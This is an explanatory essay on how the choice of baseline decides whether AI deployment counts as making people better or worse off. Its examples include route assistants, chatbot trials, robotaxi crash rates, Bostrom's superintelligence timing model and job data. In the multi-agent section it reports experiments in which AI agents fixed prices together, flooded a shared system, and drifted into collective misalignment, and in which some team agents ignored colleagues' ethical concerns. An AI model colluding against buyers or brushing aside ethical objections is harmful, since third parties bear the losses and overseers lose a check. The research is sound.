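# Choosing the baseline for judging whether AI deployment makes people better or worse off

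## What does it mean to say that AI systems together make people worse off?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems recommend routes, set prices, answer medical questions and write software. A *population of AI systems* is a collection of such systems, built by different companies and serving different users at the same time, judged by its joint effect on people. Two observers can agree on every fact about how people live today and still disagree about whether a population of AI systems has harmed those people, because each observer compares the present with a different state of affairs, called the *baseline*.

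Economists who evaluate public programmes write this kind of comparison as a subtraction. In the World Bank's *Impact evaluation in practice*, a manual for such evaluations, the effect α of a programme P on an outcome Y is

α = (Y | P = 1) − (Y | P = 0),

that is, the outcome with the programme minus the outcome without it, for the same people at the same moment. If the programme is a course of vocational training, its effect on a trainee's income is what the trainee earns after the course minus what the same trainee would have earned on the same date without it. For a population of AI systems the formula becomes

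effect = W(actual world) − W(baseline world),

where W stands for *welfare*: how well people's lives go, added up across people by some stated rule. A negative result means that the population harms people taken together, and a positive result means that it benefits them.

To say that AI systems together make people worse off is to compare how people fare with those systems to how they would have fared otherwise, and only the first can be observed. Evaluators of a training course face the same problem, so they estimate how trainees would have done without the course from a comparison group of people who didn't take it. Such a group is hard to find for AI because it also affects people who don't use it. Navigation apps, for example, can change traffic for drivers who have never opened one. Analysts therefore have to rely largely on arguments about what would have happened otherwise, and those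 who assume different alternatives will get different answers from the same data.

Philosophers have worked on the same problem in trying to define harm. On the *counterfactual comparative account*, as Johansson and Risberg state it in *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, an event harms someone if they would have been better off had it not occurred. On the *temporal account*, an event harms someone if it leaves them worse off than before. Both accounts have critics, and even *What it means to suffer harm*, which defends the temporal account, calls it the most unpopular view of the matter.

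Two medical cases show how far the accounts can diverge. Immerman, in *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account*, imagines a patient with a worsening disease whose doctor slows the decline without stopping it. The patient feels worse after the treatment than before it, yet the treatment helped. A before-and-after comparison would wrongly attribute the effects of the disease to the doctor. In Johansson and Risberg's contrasting case, a boy is recovering from a long illness when his mother gives him a drug that makes some of his symptoms permanent. He ends up no worse than he was on the day she gave it, but she has harmed him because he was on his way to full health. AI arrives in societies where some things were already getting worse and others better, so a comparison with the past can overstate or understate the harm it does.

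### Why a population can have effects that no member has

The joint effect of many AI systems can differ from the effect of any one of them. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) give an example in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*. Two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway and a beachfront road on behalf of one passenger. The motorway is worth 6 points and the beachfront 2. If both cars take the same road, congestion lowers each car's score by 3 points on the motorway or 2 on the beachfront. Suppose these points match what the passengers want. Each car then does better on the motorway whatever the other does. It gets 3 points rather than 2 if the other car takes the motorway, and 6 rather than 0 if the other car takes the beachfront. So both take the motorway, and each passenger gets 3. If the cars had taken different roads, one passenger would have got 6 and the other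 2, an average of 4.

Neither car made a mistake or disobeyed its passenger. Sourbut and colleagues prove that even when two AI agents each share their own person's preferences exactly and act on them perfectly, the only stable outcome of a game with two actions can lose nearly all of the difference between the best and worst conceivable average welfare. Payoffs like those of the prisoner's dilemma are enough. For example, each agent might get 0.99 if both show restraint and 0.01 if both grab, while a lone grabber gets 1 and leaves the other with nothing. Grabbing gives an agent more whatever the other does, so both end up with 0.01.

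Language models run into similar trouble. In one experiment from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents had to get jobs through a computer system with limited capacity. They had no other way to coordinate, so they flooded it with requests, and in one run the system accepted 117 jobs out of 2.4 million requests. In another experiment, three to eight agents competed as sellers, each trying to maximise its own profit. With a private channel between them, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still used a public listings board to match each other's prices to the penny. The agents served their owners rather well, but in a real market buyers would bear the loss.

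Contact with other agents can also change how each one behaves. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), agents that took acceptable positions when questioned alone could settle as a group on the opposite positions. The experimenters added stubborn agents to a population of 50 and later removed them. Past a tipping point, the shift could persist after the stubborn agents were gone. In *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues gave business problems to single agents and to teams, and scored the answers on profitability and ethics. On a task about raising a bank's lending profits, the single agent scored 0.1 for profitability and 1.0 for ethics, while the team scored 0.8 and 0.35. Team members with narrow roles tended to finish their own part without considering the whole, and some ignored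 emails from colleagues who raised ethical concerns. The gap varied considerably between models, and was much smaller for Claude Opus 4.5 than for Opus 4.1.

None of these experiments measured anyone's welfare. The claim that bank customers would suffer is inferred from what the agents proposed. But the experiments do show that testing systems one at a time cannot establish how a population of them will behave. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) makes the general point about alignment, the goal of making AI systems act in accordance with human values or intentions. He argues that alignment does not generally compose, meaning that systems that are each aligned can form a harmful collective. He adds that a harmful outcome does not by itself prove that any system was misaligned. One can therefore judge that a population of AI systems makes people worse off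 without finding fault with any one of them.

### The candidate baselines

The simplest baseline is the level of welfare just before deployment. Its great advantage is that someone may have measured it. The other candidates are all counterfactuals, which describe what would have happened if some stated thing had been different.

In the *no-AI world*, nobody ever deployed advanced AI, and whatever would have replaced it is in place. Tappin argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that to find the effect of chatbot use on individuals and society, we should compare it with whatever people would have been doing otherwise. For example, someone who asks a chatbot about a persistent cough might otherwise have called a doctor or ignored the cough for another month. The chatbot looks much better compared with ignoring the cough than with calling a doctor.

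The *trend baseline* is the level that welfare would have reached if its pre-deployment trend had continued. An analyst finds it by extending that trend, without asking what would have taken AI's place. It is often close to the level of welfare in the no-AI world, but the two differ if the trend was about to change for some unrelated reason.

The remaining baselines keep AI but change something about it. In the *redesign baseline*, developers deploy AI for the same purposes but build it differently. In the *coordination baseline*, the same AI systems act on a joint plan for people's welfare instead of each serving its own user or owner. The *best feasible alternative* is the best arrangement that the relevant people could have brought about, which rules out plans that nobody had the power to enforce or that users would soon have abandoned. People may well be better off with a population of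 AI systems than they would be without AI, but worse off than they would be under any of these three baselines.

To isolate the baseline's effect on the verdict, we must keep the rule for adding up welfare fixed. We use the simple average throughout, counting everyone equally, as Sourbut and colleagues do.

### An illustration with two roads

The numbers below are invented, and they describe no real city. Commuters can reach work by a highway or by a side road. The highway always takes 60 minutes. The side road takes 50 minutes multiplied by the share of drivers on it, so it is nearly empty and very fast when few people know about it. Shorter journeys are the only thing that matters to anyone's welfare. If a share *x* of drivers takes the side road, the average journey in minutes is

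*x* · 50*x* + (1 − *x*) · 60 = 50*x*² − 60*x* + 60.

Before deployment, 10% of drivers knew the side road. Their trip took 5 minutes and everyone else spent 60 on the highway, so the average was 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 60 = 54.5 minutes. More drivers were already learning about the side road, and if that trend had continued, 30% would know it by now. Their trip would take 15 minutes, and the average would be 0.3 × 15 + 0.7 × 60 = 46.5 minutes.

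Then AI route assistants arrived, and every driver now has one. Each assistant looks for the fastest route for its own user. That is the side road, which takes 50 minutes even with everyone on it, so everyone takes it and the average is 50 minutes. The arrangement is stable because no driver could save time by switching to the highway.

The best arrangement instead puts 60% of drivers on the side road, since the formula reaches its minimum where 100*x* − 60 = 0, at *x* = 0.6. The side road then takes 30 minutes, and the average is 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 60 = 42 minutes. The ratio of 50 to 42, about 1.19, is the *price of anarchy*, a standard measure of what people lose when each party acts for itself. But this plan puts two in five drivers on a road that takes twice as long as the other. Suppose that drivers would refuse it, and would accept at most a rota that puts one in five on the highway each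 day. The side road then carries 80% of drivers and takes 40 minutes, for an average of 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 60 = 44 minutes.

Another comparison is with a single driver who gives up the assistant while everyone else keeps theirs. If drivers now depend on the assistants to find the side road, including the few who once knew the way, this driver goes back to the highway and spends 60 minutes instead of 50.

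| Compared with | Share on side road | Minutes in the baseline | Minutes now | Effect of the assistants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The past, before deployment | 10% | 54.5 | 50 | 4.5 minutes better |
| Trend baseline | 30% | 46.5 | 50 | 3.5 minutes worse |
| Coordination baseline (best split) | 60% | 42 | 50 | 8 minutes worse |
| Best feasible alternative (split that drivers accept) | 80% | 44 | 50 | 6 minutes worse |
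| One driver alone gives up the assistant | everyone else | 60, for that driver | 50 | 10 minutes better, for that driver |

The column for the present has the same value in every row. The assistants have left drivers better off than they were in the past, but worse off than they would have been if the trend had continued, or under either the best split or the acceptable split.

The no-AI world has no row because its value depends on what drivers would have done without the assistants. This baseline matches the trend if knowledge of the side road would have kept spreading as before, but not if paper maps or radio bulletins would have spread it faster, or a new housing estate would have filled the area with strangers. The average is 50 minutes when exactly 20% of drivers use the side road, so the assistants count as beneficial if fewer than a fifth would have known about it, and as harmful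 if the share would have been between a fifth and everyone. A redesign baseline likewise depends on which redesign is assumed. Developers might, for instance, build assistants that count the delay a driver imposes on others as well as the driver's own time. At a share of 60%, using the side road would take 30 minutes and add 30 minutes of delay spread over other people. That total equals the highway's, so traffic would settle at the best split without any central plan.

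The last row of the table shows that every driver would pay up to the value of ten minutes a day to keep an assistant, even drivers who would have been better off had the old trend continued. This is because a driver who gives up the assistant alone loses the fast route but gets no relief from the crowding, since everyone else is still on the side road. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar pattern in social media. In experiments with real incentives, college students placed a positive value on TikTok and Instagram by the standard measure, which takes everyone else's use as given. Counting the losses that the platforms impose on non-users made the estimated welfare negative, and large shares of active users preferred that each platform not exist.

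An average also doesn't show who gains and who loses. Compared with the past, the 90% of drivers who used to sit on the highway each save 10 minutes, and the 10% who had the side road to themselves each lose 45. In *Informational Braess' Paradox*, Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2016) studied how route guidance changes traffic when drivers know different roads. They proved that in a class of simple networks, which includes two parallel roads, drivers who learn of new routes are never worse off for it, though other drivers can be. In any network outside that class, some patterns of congestion give even the newly informed drivers longer journeys, and Acemoglu and colleagues note that few real road networks fall inside it. The two-road example therefore favors the assistants in one respect, since it excludes any harm to drivers from learning of new routes themselves.

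The split between winners and losers is also why the welfare rule is held fixed. If each arrangement were judged by its slowest journey on a given morning, the current one, with the assistants, would be better than every baseline in the table, because that journey takes 50 minutes now and 60 minutes in each baseline.

Simulations of real streets show a similar pattern, though for carbon dioxide emissions rather than travel time. In *The Traffic Concentration Effects of Urban Navigation Services*, Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) modelled the morning peak in Florence, Milan and Rome. They raised the share of drivers who follow a navigation service from zero to 100% in steps of ten points, and had the others choose routes from a rough knowledge of the network. In heavy traffic in Florence, emissions were lowest when 70–80% of drivers followed a service. Emissions rose beyond that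 share, but were still lower at full adoption than with no service. In Rome, emissions were lowest when 20% of drivers followed Bing Maps, and at high adoption they were 9.1% above the level with no service. In Milan, by contrast, Google Maps and the TomTom services cut emissions by 19–22% at full adoption.

Cornacchia and colleagues attribute the difference to the roads that receive the extra traffic, which were already full in Rome but had room to spare in Milan. Their baseline depends on an assumption about how well drivers would find their own way without the services. If they had assumed that drivers knew the roads less well, every service would have looked better. Even TomTom's eco-routing, which takes account of fuel use on each trip, showed much the same pattern as the other services as more drivers adopted it.

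## Are people worse off than they would be without advanced AI?

The road example left out the no-AI world because its value depended on what drivers would have done without their assistants. To describe any no-AI world, an analyst has to specify which systems are missing, since when, and what people use instead.

A world without chatbots still has telephones, search engines and doctors, and may have spam filters and navigation apps. The comparison also depends on whether chatbots never came out or disappear tomorrow, because people adapt. Someone who wanted company would have called a friend if chatbots had never come out, but might have lost the habit of calling if they disappeared tomorrow. Even someone who has never used a chatbot may have different alternatives now because, as Tappin points out, the friend they would call may be busy talking to one.

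The hardest part of describing a world without advanced AI is specifying what would take its place, including what society would have done with the money. A contributor to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care* objects to the common claim that patients need AI therapists because there are too few human ones. The contributor argues that the money now going into AI therapy could train many professionals and rebuild community spaces. If so, AI therapy displaces human care that patients could have had. But an investor who backs a chatbot company would not necessarily have paid for therapists instead. The contributor's argument therefore describes the best feasible alternative to AI therapy, which may differ from what would have happened without AI.

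### What a chatbot replaces

Tappin argues that whether a chatbot's effect is positive or negative can depend on what the chatbot replaces. Similarly, a new drug can do better than a placebo but worse than the treatment patients already receive, which is why researchers usually test it against that treatment. Much research on chatbots doesn't compare them with what they replace. For instance, an experiment that compares a flattering chatbot with a blunt one measures the effect of a design choice, since both groups use AI.

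The trial of Therabot, a chatbot that experts had adapted for mental health treatment, did include people who weren't given it. All the participants had clinical-level symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder. Some used Therabot for four weeks, while the others went on a waiting list for it. Symptoms of all three disorders improved significantly more in the Therabot group. Critics objected to the waiting list, partly because other research suggests that being on one can make symptoms worse. A patient who knows that treatment exists but can't have it yet may do worse than one who was never told about it. Tappin adds that the university's press release and the news coverage suggested that Therabot rivalled human therapy, which the trial had not tested. Still, some patients may otherwise face months of waiting, and for them the waiting list was the right comparison.

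Tappin also describes a set of experiments on loneliness that compared chatbots with several alternatives. In one, researchers randomly assigned people to spend 15 minutes talking to GPT-3, talking to an anonymous stranger online, watching YouTube or sitting alone with their thoughts. Loneliness fell by about the same amount in the first two groups and did not fall in the others. In another, people assigned to talk to GPT-4 every day for a week were less lonely on most days than people who were not. In a third, GPT-4 reduced loneliness more than writing in a journal did. None of the experiments compared the chatbot with time spent among friends or family. Tappin criticises the researchers for dropping some participants based on answers given after the experiment, which can bias the results.

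Invented numbers show how much the missing comparison could matter. Suppose that 15 minutes with a chatbot lowers loneliness by 6 points on some scale, the same time with a friend lowers it by 10, and a video does nothing. If a share *f* of chatbot sessions replaces time with friends and the rest replaces videos, the average effect of the chatbot is

6 − 10*f* points.

Chatbots then reduce loneliness if fewer than 60% of sessions replace friends, and increase it if more do. To learn which is true, researchers have to find out what people have stopped doing to use chatbots, because even perfect measurements of the 6 and the 10 would not show it.

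Studies of what people know show a similar pattern. In two experiments on US crime rates and vaccine safety, people explored the topics with ChatGPT, searched the internet, or did neither. Both ChatGPT and internet searches left people with more accurate beliefs than no exploration did, with no clear difference between the two. A later British study found the same with more topics and newer chatbots. A 2026 review looked at a harder test, experiments that compared chatbots with expert material from bodies such as the World Health Organization, and found that chatbots sometimes did as well or better, and sometimes worse. In a separate study, ChatGPT's fact-checks were less helpful to people judging headlines than fact-checks by human researchers. Most of this work used versions of ChatGPT that are now well out of date, and Tappin expects newer models with built-in search to do better. That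 could change the results against expert sources, but few people who ask a chatbot would otherwise have read a World Health Organization report.

The comparison also depends on how many people each alternative reaches. Chatbots used to persuade voters have a consistently large effect compared with no message, a smaller one compared with written text, and an uncertain advantage over video advertisements. But few voters will sit through a ten-minute political conversation with a machine. Suppose that a chatbot changes the minds of 4% of those who use it and an advertisement changes the minds of 1% of those who see it. If the advertisement reaches twenty times as many people, a campaign that switches to chatbots persuades only a fifth as many voters. This doesn't settle whether the switch is good or bad for voters, since political advertisements are often misleading too.

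The same gap appears in law. The European Union's AI Act prohibits manipulative AI that leads people to take a decision they "would not have otherwise taken" and causes significant harm, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. Tappin finds no definition of "otherwise" in the Act or its guidelines. It could mean no AI at all, a different version of the same AI, or the other sources of information a person might have used. A shopping assistant that talks someone into a bad loan is to blame under the first reading if the person would not have borrowed without it, but may not be under the last if a human salesperson would have sold them the same loan.

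### Robotaxis and the choice of driver

Driving allows firmer comparisons than conversation, because crashes are easier to count than changes in loneliness. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research organisation, covers about 50 million miles that Waymo's taxis drove without a human driver in four cities between 2021 and 2024. The taxis had 64 crashes of the kind that people would normally report to the police. That is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same places, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The taxis' rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, it was 4% higher.

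Even this baseline took considerable work to build. Companies had to report very minor incidents, such as a car scraping its underside while entering a car park, whereas people leave about half of all crashes unreported. The researchers therefore went through 736 crashes involving automated vehicles from several companies and kept only the 22% that a reasonable person would probably have reported. Comparing the raw counts would have made the robotaxis look much worse.

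Loupia's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026) reports that, by the company's count, Waymo's total had grown to 271 million driverless miles by September 2026, with 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) gives the reduction as a percentage, which implies about 185 injury crashes for Waymo and about 1,026 for human drivers. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes Than Humans* (2026) gives the reduction for serious crashes. These are the company's own figures, but the 82% is very close to the 81% that IIHS found independently in the earlier data.

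Waymo's benchmark is the human crash rate on surface streets, and IIHS likewise compares the taxis with human drivers as a whole. Both benchmarks include people who drive drunk, drowsy or looking at a phone. A passenger who would otherwise have driven home sober and alert gives up a safer alternative than the average. To match the robotaxis in the IIHS data, such a driver would have to crash less than a third as often as the average driver (1.28 ÷ 4.06 ≈ 0.32). The last two rows below are based on illustrative assumptions that a sober, attentive driver crashes half as often as the average and that the safety equipment in a new car prevents 40% of the remaining crashes.

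| What the robotaxi replaces | Human crashes per million miles | Robotaxi crashes per million miles | Effect of the robotaxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average driver (measured) | 4.06 | 1.28 | 68% fewer |
| Sober, attentive driver (assumed) | 2.03 | 1.28 | 37% fewer |
| The same driver in a new car with driver assistance (assumed) | 1.22 | 1.28 | 5% more |

The real figure for the last row could be higher or lower. Automatic braking should prevent some crashes, but IIHS warns that systems that steer and brake under a driver's supervision have their own risks, because supervising is monotonous and many drivers trust the technology too much. The average driver is the right comparison if robotaxis replace a cross-section of driving. The measured 68% overstates the benefit if they mostly replace careful people in new cars, and understates it if they mostly replace people driving home from bars.

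Some robotaxi rides don't replace driving, because the passenger would otherwise have taken a train or stayed at home. If those alternatives carry no crash risk, every million robotaxi miles adds 1.28 crashes, and replacing a million miles of average human driving removes 4.06. The total number of crashes then falls only if at least 32% of robotaxi miles replace human driving, which can't be determined from a crash rate per mile.

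Even a large average benefit can be hard to see from individual cases. Lehner and Yeo (2025), in *When is using AI the rational choice?*, give the example of Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. In September 2023 a report found that its cars had 94% fewer at-fault accidents than comparable human-driven taxis in San Francisco. About a week later a human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. California withdrew the company's licence, and General Motors later abandoned robotaxis. A human driver would probably not have made that mistake, and in the response it outweighed the accidents the cars had avoided.

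Lehner and Yeo explain the asymmetry with a made-up example from cancer screening. For every 1,000 patients, the AI helps a clinician find 25 cancers that the clinician would have missed alone and leads the clinician to miss 10 that the clinician would otherwise have found, a net gain of 15. But hospitals investigate missed cancers and rarely investigate correct diagnoses, so Lehner and Yeo assume that reviewers trace 80% of the harmful cases to the AI and only 1% of the helpful ones. Reviewers would then learn of eight patients whom the AI harmed and, on average, 0.25 whom it helped. Anyone who judges AI by the cases reviewers identify will therefore tend to think that people would be better off without it, even when they would be worse off.

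### Superintelligence and a world without it

The largest comparison of this kind concerns superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks whether people now alive would live longer with it or without it. He argues that the world without it is not as safe as usually assumed, since about 170,000 people already die every day. He compares superintelligence to dangerous surgery for an otherwise fatal disease.

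In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. That is roughly the difference between global life expectancy at birth, about 73, and the median age, a little over 30. If superintelligence goes well, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old today, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. With a probability *x* of that, an immediate launch raises life expectancy whenever

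(1 − *x*) · 1,400 > 40,

that is, whenever *x* is below about 97%. The threshold is so high because the prize is so large. If success would give people 60 years instead of 1,400, it would fall to 33%.

This model has only two options, and the answer changes once there is a third. Suppose that a launch today carries a 50% risk. It gives 700 expected years, far more than the 40 without superintelligence. Now suppose that five years of safety research would cut the risk to 10%. Some people would die in the meantime, at a rate of 1 in 40 a year. For a launch after *t* years, Bostrom's formula for expected remaining years is

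E(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*)) / *m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) · (1 − *P*(*t*)) / *m*₁,

where *m*₀ = 1/40 is the yearly death rate before launch, *m*₁ = 1/1,400 is the rate after a successful one, and *P*(*t*) is the risk at launch. The first term counts the years that people live while they wait, which here average 4.7. The second is the chance of surviving the wait (88%) times the chance that the launch succeeds (90%) times 1,400, or about 1,112 years. The total is about 1,117. An immediate launch therefore leaves people 660 years better off than they would be without superintelligence, and 417 years worse off than they would be with a later launch. For the 12% who would die during the wait, though, the later launch is the worse option.

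Waiting pays only if the risk actually falls. If it stayed at 50%, the five-year delay would reduce expected life from 700 years to about 622. To break even, the delay would have to bring the risk down to about 44%. When the risk falls at a steady rate *r* from a starting level *p*₀, Bostrom finds the best time to launch to be

*t** = (1/*r*) · ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or immediately if that number is negative. For a starting risk of 50%, the formula gives these results:

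| Yearly fall in risk | Best wait | Risk at launch | Expected years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 50% | 700 |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% | 774 |
| 27.5% (from 50% to 10% in five years) | 6.1 years | 7% | 1,123 |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% | 1,330 |

Very slow progress makes waiting pointless, and very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary. The longest waits lie in between.

A delay can also prolong exposure to dangers from AI that already exists. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) separates the danger of advancing to more capable systems, which stops during a pause, from the danger of living with current ones, which continues. In its model, safety research gradually reduces the second danger, so a long pause adds less exposure than its length suggests. If research cuts this danger at a rate of 10% a month, a twelve-month pause adds only as much exposure as seven months at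 the initial level. If research achieves nothing, the pause adds the full twelve months of exposure and brings no benefit.

Bostrom then adds complications, some of which matter a great deal even to the original choice between launching now and never launching. If people value each future year about 3% less than the year before, the distant centuries count for little. By his formula, never launching is then worth 18.2 discounted years and a launch certain to succeed is worth 32.6, so the highest risk worth taking drops from 97% to 44%. An immediate launch at 50% risk would leave people worse off than no launch. A launch in five years at 10% risk, worth 26.6 discounted years, would still be better than either. If life after a successful launch were also twice as good as life now, the threshold would rise to 72%.

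Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system capable enough to launch, because they can then study that system directly. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach that point quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment. He lists many ways a pause could go wrong, such as shifting the work to less careful developers or becoming a permanent ban, and says his models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

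### Objections to Bostrom's model

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* drew many objections when Bostrom posted it on the forum LessWrong. One was to the main models' assumption that a world without superintelligence would have no major medical breakthrough. Several commenters suggested that ordinary biotechnology, less powerful AI or freezing bodies for later revival might extend life too. One called the choice between building superintelligence and giving up on ambitious progress a false dichotomy. Suppose that without superintelligence people had one chance in four of getting the same 1,400 years by other means. Their life expectancy would be 380 years instead of 40, and the highest worthwhile risk would be 73%. With an even chance, their life expectancy would be 720 years, and a launch at 50% risk would reduce it.

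Bostrom replied that progress in longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait longer, but that it has been slow so far, and that very few people have signed up to have their bodies frozen. His paper also includes a scenario in which death rates fall to the level of a healthy 20-year-old just as superintelligence becomes possible. In that scenario the best pause is longer, though not dramatically so at a 3% discount rate. One critic answered that Bostrom tests what such a breakthrough would do without estimating how likely it is. This criticism seems right, and it matters most for the choice between now and never, where the baseline depends directly on the chance of a breakthrough.

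The model's worst outcome is that everyone dies. The commenter cousin_it argued that superintelligence could also make life worse than death, for example if powerful people used it to dominate everyone else forever. Another commenter doubted this because machines that outperform people at everything would remove the economic reason for servitude. Cousin_it answered that powerful people also want to feel dominant. Even a moderate chance of such a future would change the model's result. Suppose a launch carries a 50% risk of death and a 24% chance of 1,400 years that are as bad as the good ones are good. That is enough to cancel the whole gain over a world without superintelligence.

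Others object to what the model counts as welfare. Jan Kulveit pointed out that people want things besides long and pleasant lives, such as happy lives for their children or a world that doesn't end. Bostrom agreed, but noted that concern for ageing parents favours an earlier launch. The model also gives no weight to people not yet born. One commenter illustrated this by comparing a 97% chance that everyone dies with the certain death of 97% of people, where the other 3% live for 1,400 years. The model rates the two equally, although humanity survives in the second case. Bostrom answered that 97% is only the point at which life expectancy stops rising, and that he had never called such a risk acceptable.

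Bostrom's broader defence is that he chose to study the interests of existing people on their own, as only one part of a more complete moral view. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds this too convenient, since it lets Bostrom disown the reckless policies that others may draw from Bostrom's paper. Haggstrom also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent, and thinks that at least a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. This objection would stand even if everyone accepted the numbers, just as a surgeon who operates without asking wrongs the patient even when the odds are good.

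### How far a world without AI can be known

The comparisons above become less certain the more the imagined world differs from the actual one. Researchers can replace 15 minutes of chatbot use with a video and measure what happens. They can estimate what human drivers would have done over 271 million miles, because people still drive on the same streets. A world that never had chatbots is much harder to study. Nautilus' *AI Might Not Harm Us in the Way You Think* notes that it would now be difficult to find a comparison group that has never used one. In the same article, Sam Gilbert, who studies how people hand mental work over to tools, says it would be unethical to deny people a technology throughout a long trial.

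Tappin suggests borrowing methods from research on social media, such as time-use diaries and experiments that pay people to stop using a product for a while. These could show what an individual does without a chatbot, but not how that person would live if advanced AI didn't exist. The person still lives among people who use chatbots, works for an employer that may expect chatbot use, and reads websites that chatbots helped to write. The price users put on keeping a chatbot has the same limitation.

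To describe a whole society without AI, an analyst has to guess what investors would have funded, which jobs would exist, what scientists would have discovered, and how each of these would have affected the others. If the description needs ten independent guesses and each is 90% likely to be right, the chance that all ten are right is about 35%. The number of guesses also grows with the period being compared. Without AI, last year would have differed mainly in how people worked, searched for information and talked, but by 2050 there might be different governments and different cures, and many of the people alive would be people who were never born in the world with AI.

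## Are people worse off than the trend before deployment would have left them?

The trend baseline avoids most of the guesswork in describing a world without AI, because the analyst only has to assume that whatever drove the old trend would have kept driving it. People arguing about AI often confuse this baseline with the level of welfare just before deployment, or with the no-AI world, which the trend is usually meant to estimate. If wages rose by 1% a year before AI and have risen by 0.5% a year since, people are better off than they were just before deployment but worse off than the trend would have left them. Neither comparison settles whether AI held wages back, because a war or a recession might have slowed wage growth anyway.

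### Three methods and what each assumes

In an invented town, average income was $40,000 in 2020, $41,000 in 2021 and $42,000 in 2022. Firms there adopted AI at the start of 2023. Income then rose by $500 a year and reached $43,500 in 2025.

A *before-and-after* comparison subtracts the last income figure before adoption from the latest one, which gives a gain of $1,500. It assumes that, without AI, income would have stayed at $42,000 for three years, which is hard to believe because income in the town had been rising by $1,000 a year.

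An *interrupted time series* fits a line to the years before deployment and measures how far later outcomes depart from it. A common version is

*Y* = *a* + *b*·*t* + *c*·*D* + *d*·*t*·*D*,

where *Y* is the outcome, *t* counts years from the last one before deployment, and *D* is 0 before deployment and 1 after it. The first two terms are the trend baseline, *c* is any sudden jump, and *d* is any change in slope. In the invented town *a* is 42,000, *b* is 1,000, *c* is 0 and *d* is −500. The estimated effect in 2025 is therefore 3 × (−500), a loss of $1,500. This method assumes that the old trend would have continued and that nothing else bent it at the same time.

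*Difference-in-differences* uses a comparison group to catch those other causes. Suppose a neighbouring town had no AI. Its income also rose by $1,000 a year up to 2022, when it reached $38,000, but it was only $38,500 in 2025, perhaps because energy prices had gone up. The estimate is the change in the first town minus the change in the second:

(43,500 − 42,000) − (38,500 − 38,000) = 1,000.

Now AI appears to have raised income by $1,000. This assumes that both towns' incomes would have changed by the same amount without AI, which economists call *parallel trends*. Nobody can check this for the years after 2022, but analysts can check whether the towns' incomes moved together before then. Liberty Street Economics, a blog of the New York Federal Reserve, describes the equivalent check for AI and job advertisements. Advertisements for occupations more and less exposed to AI should follow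 the same path until ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and a lasting gap should open some time after.

The last of the three estimates is the most believable here, but only if AI did not affect incomes in the neighbouring town. Suppose that firms in the first town used AI to win customers from the second, and that this lowered each neighbour's income by $1,000. Without AI, incomes in both towns would have risen by $1,500, which is how much they rose in the first town with it. The method would then show a gain of $1,000, even though AI did nothing for the first town and harmed the second. If both towns adopt AI, the method measures only the difference between the two effects, so the estimate would be zero even if AI cut everyone's income by $5,000.

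Because AI has left so few workers untouched, researchers studying its effect on work mostly compare occupations where it can do much of the work with occupations where it can do little. They can learn how the first group fared relative to the second, but not how AI affected both groups together.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known study of this kind, *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (2026) by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, uses records from the payroll company ADP that cover 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month, up to June 2026. It sorts occupations into fifths by how many of their tasks a language model could help with. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment since November 2022 has fallen by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grown by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed jobs is therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown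 at the same rate as in the other jobs (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81).

Older workers show no comparable gap, and employment across the whole sample has grown by about 6%. The gap among young workers comes from reduced hiring, since the rate at which workers leave their jobs has fallen in both exposed and unexposed occupations. The losses are concentrated where people use AI to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising where people mostly use it to assist their own work.

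The 19% measures how far employment in exposed and less exposed occupations has diverged, and it would overstate lost jobs if some young people shut out of exposed occupations went into less exposed ones. Of every 100 young workers in November 2022, about 57 were in exposed jobs and 43 in less exposed ones. Exposed jobs have since lost about 6 of these workers, and less exposed jobs have gained about 4, or 10%. If exposed jobs had also grown by 10%, they would have about 12 more young workers than they do now. In the extreme case, AI diverted all 4 of the extra workers in less exposed jobs from exposed ones. AI would then have changed which jobs young people hold but caused no net loss of jobs among them, and the small fall in their total employment would have some other cause. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have measured AI's causal effect, and they name movement to firms outside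 their sample as a particular concern.

The choice of starting date is a bigger problem. During the pandemic, exposed occupations did unusually well because many of them could be done from home. They lost that advantage after mid-2020, were roughly back to their 2018–19 position relative to the least exposed occupations by November 2022, and then continued to decline. The table shows how the result for 22-to-25-year-olds depends on the starting date, the data and the adjustments. All figures compare the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed.

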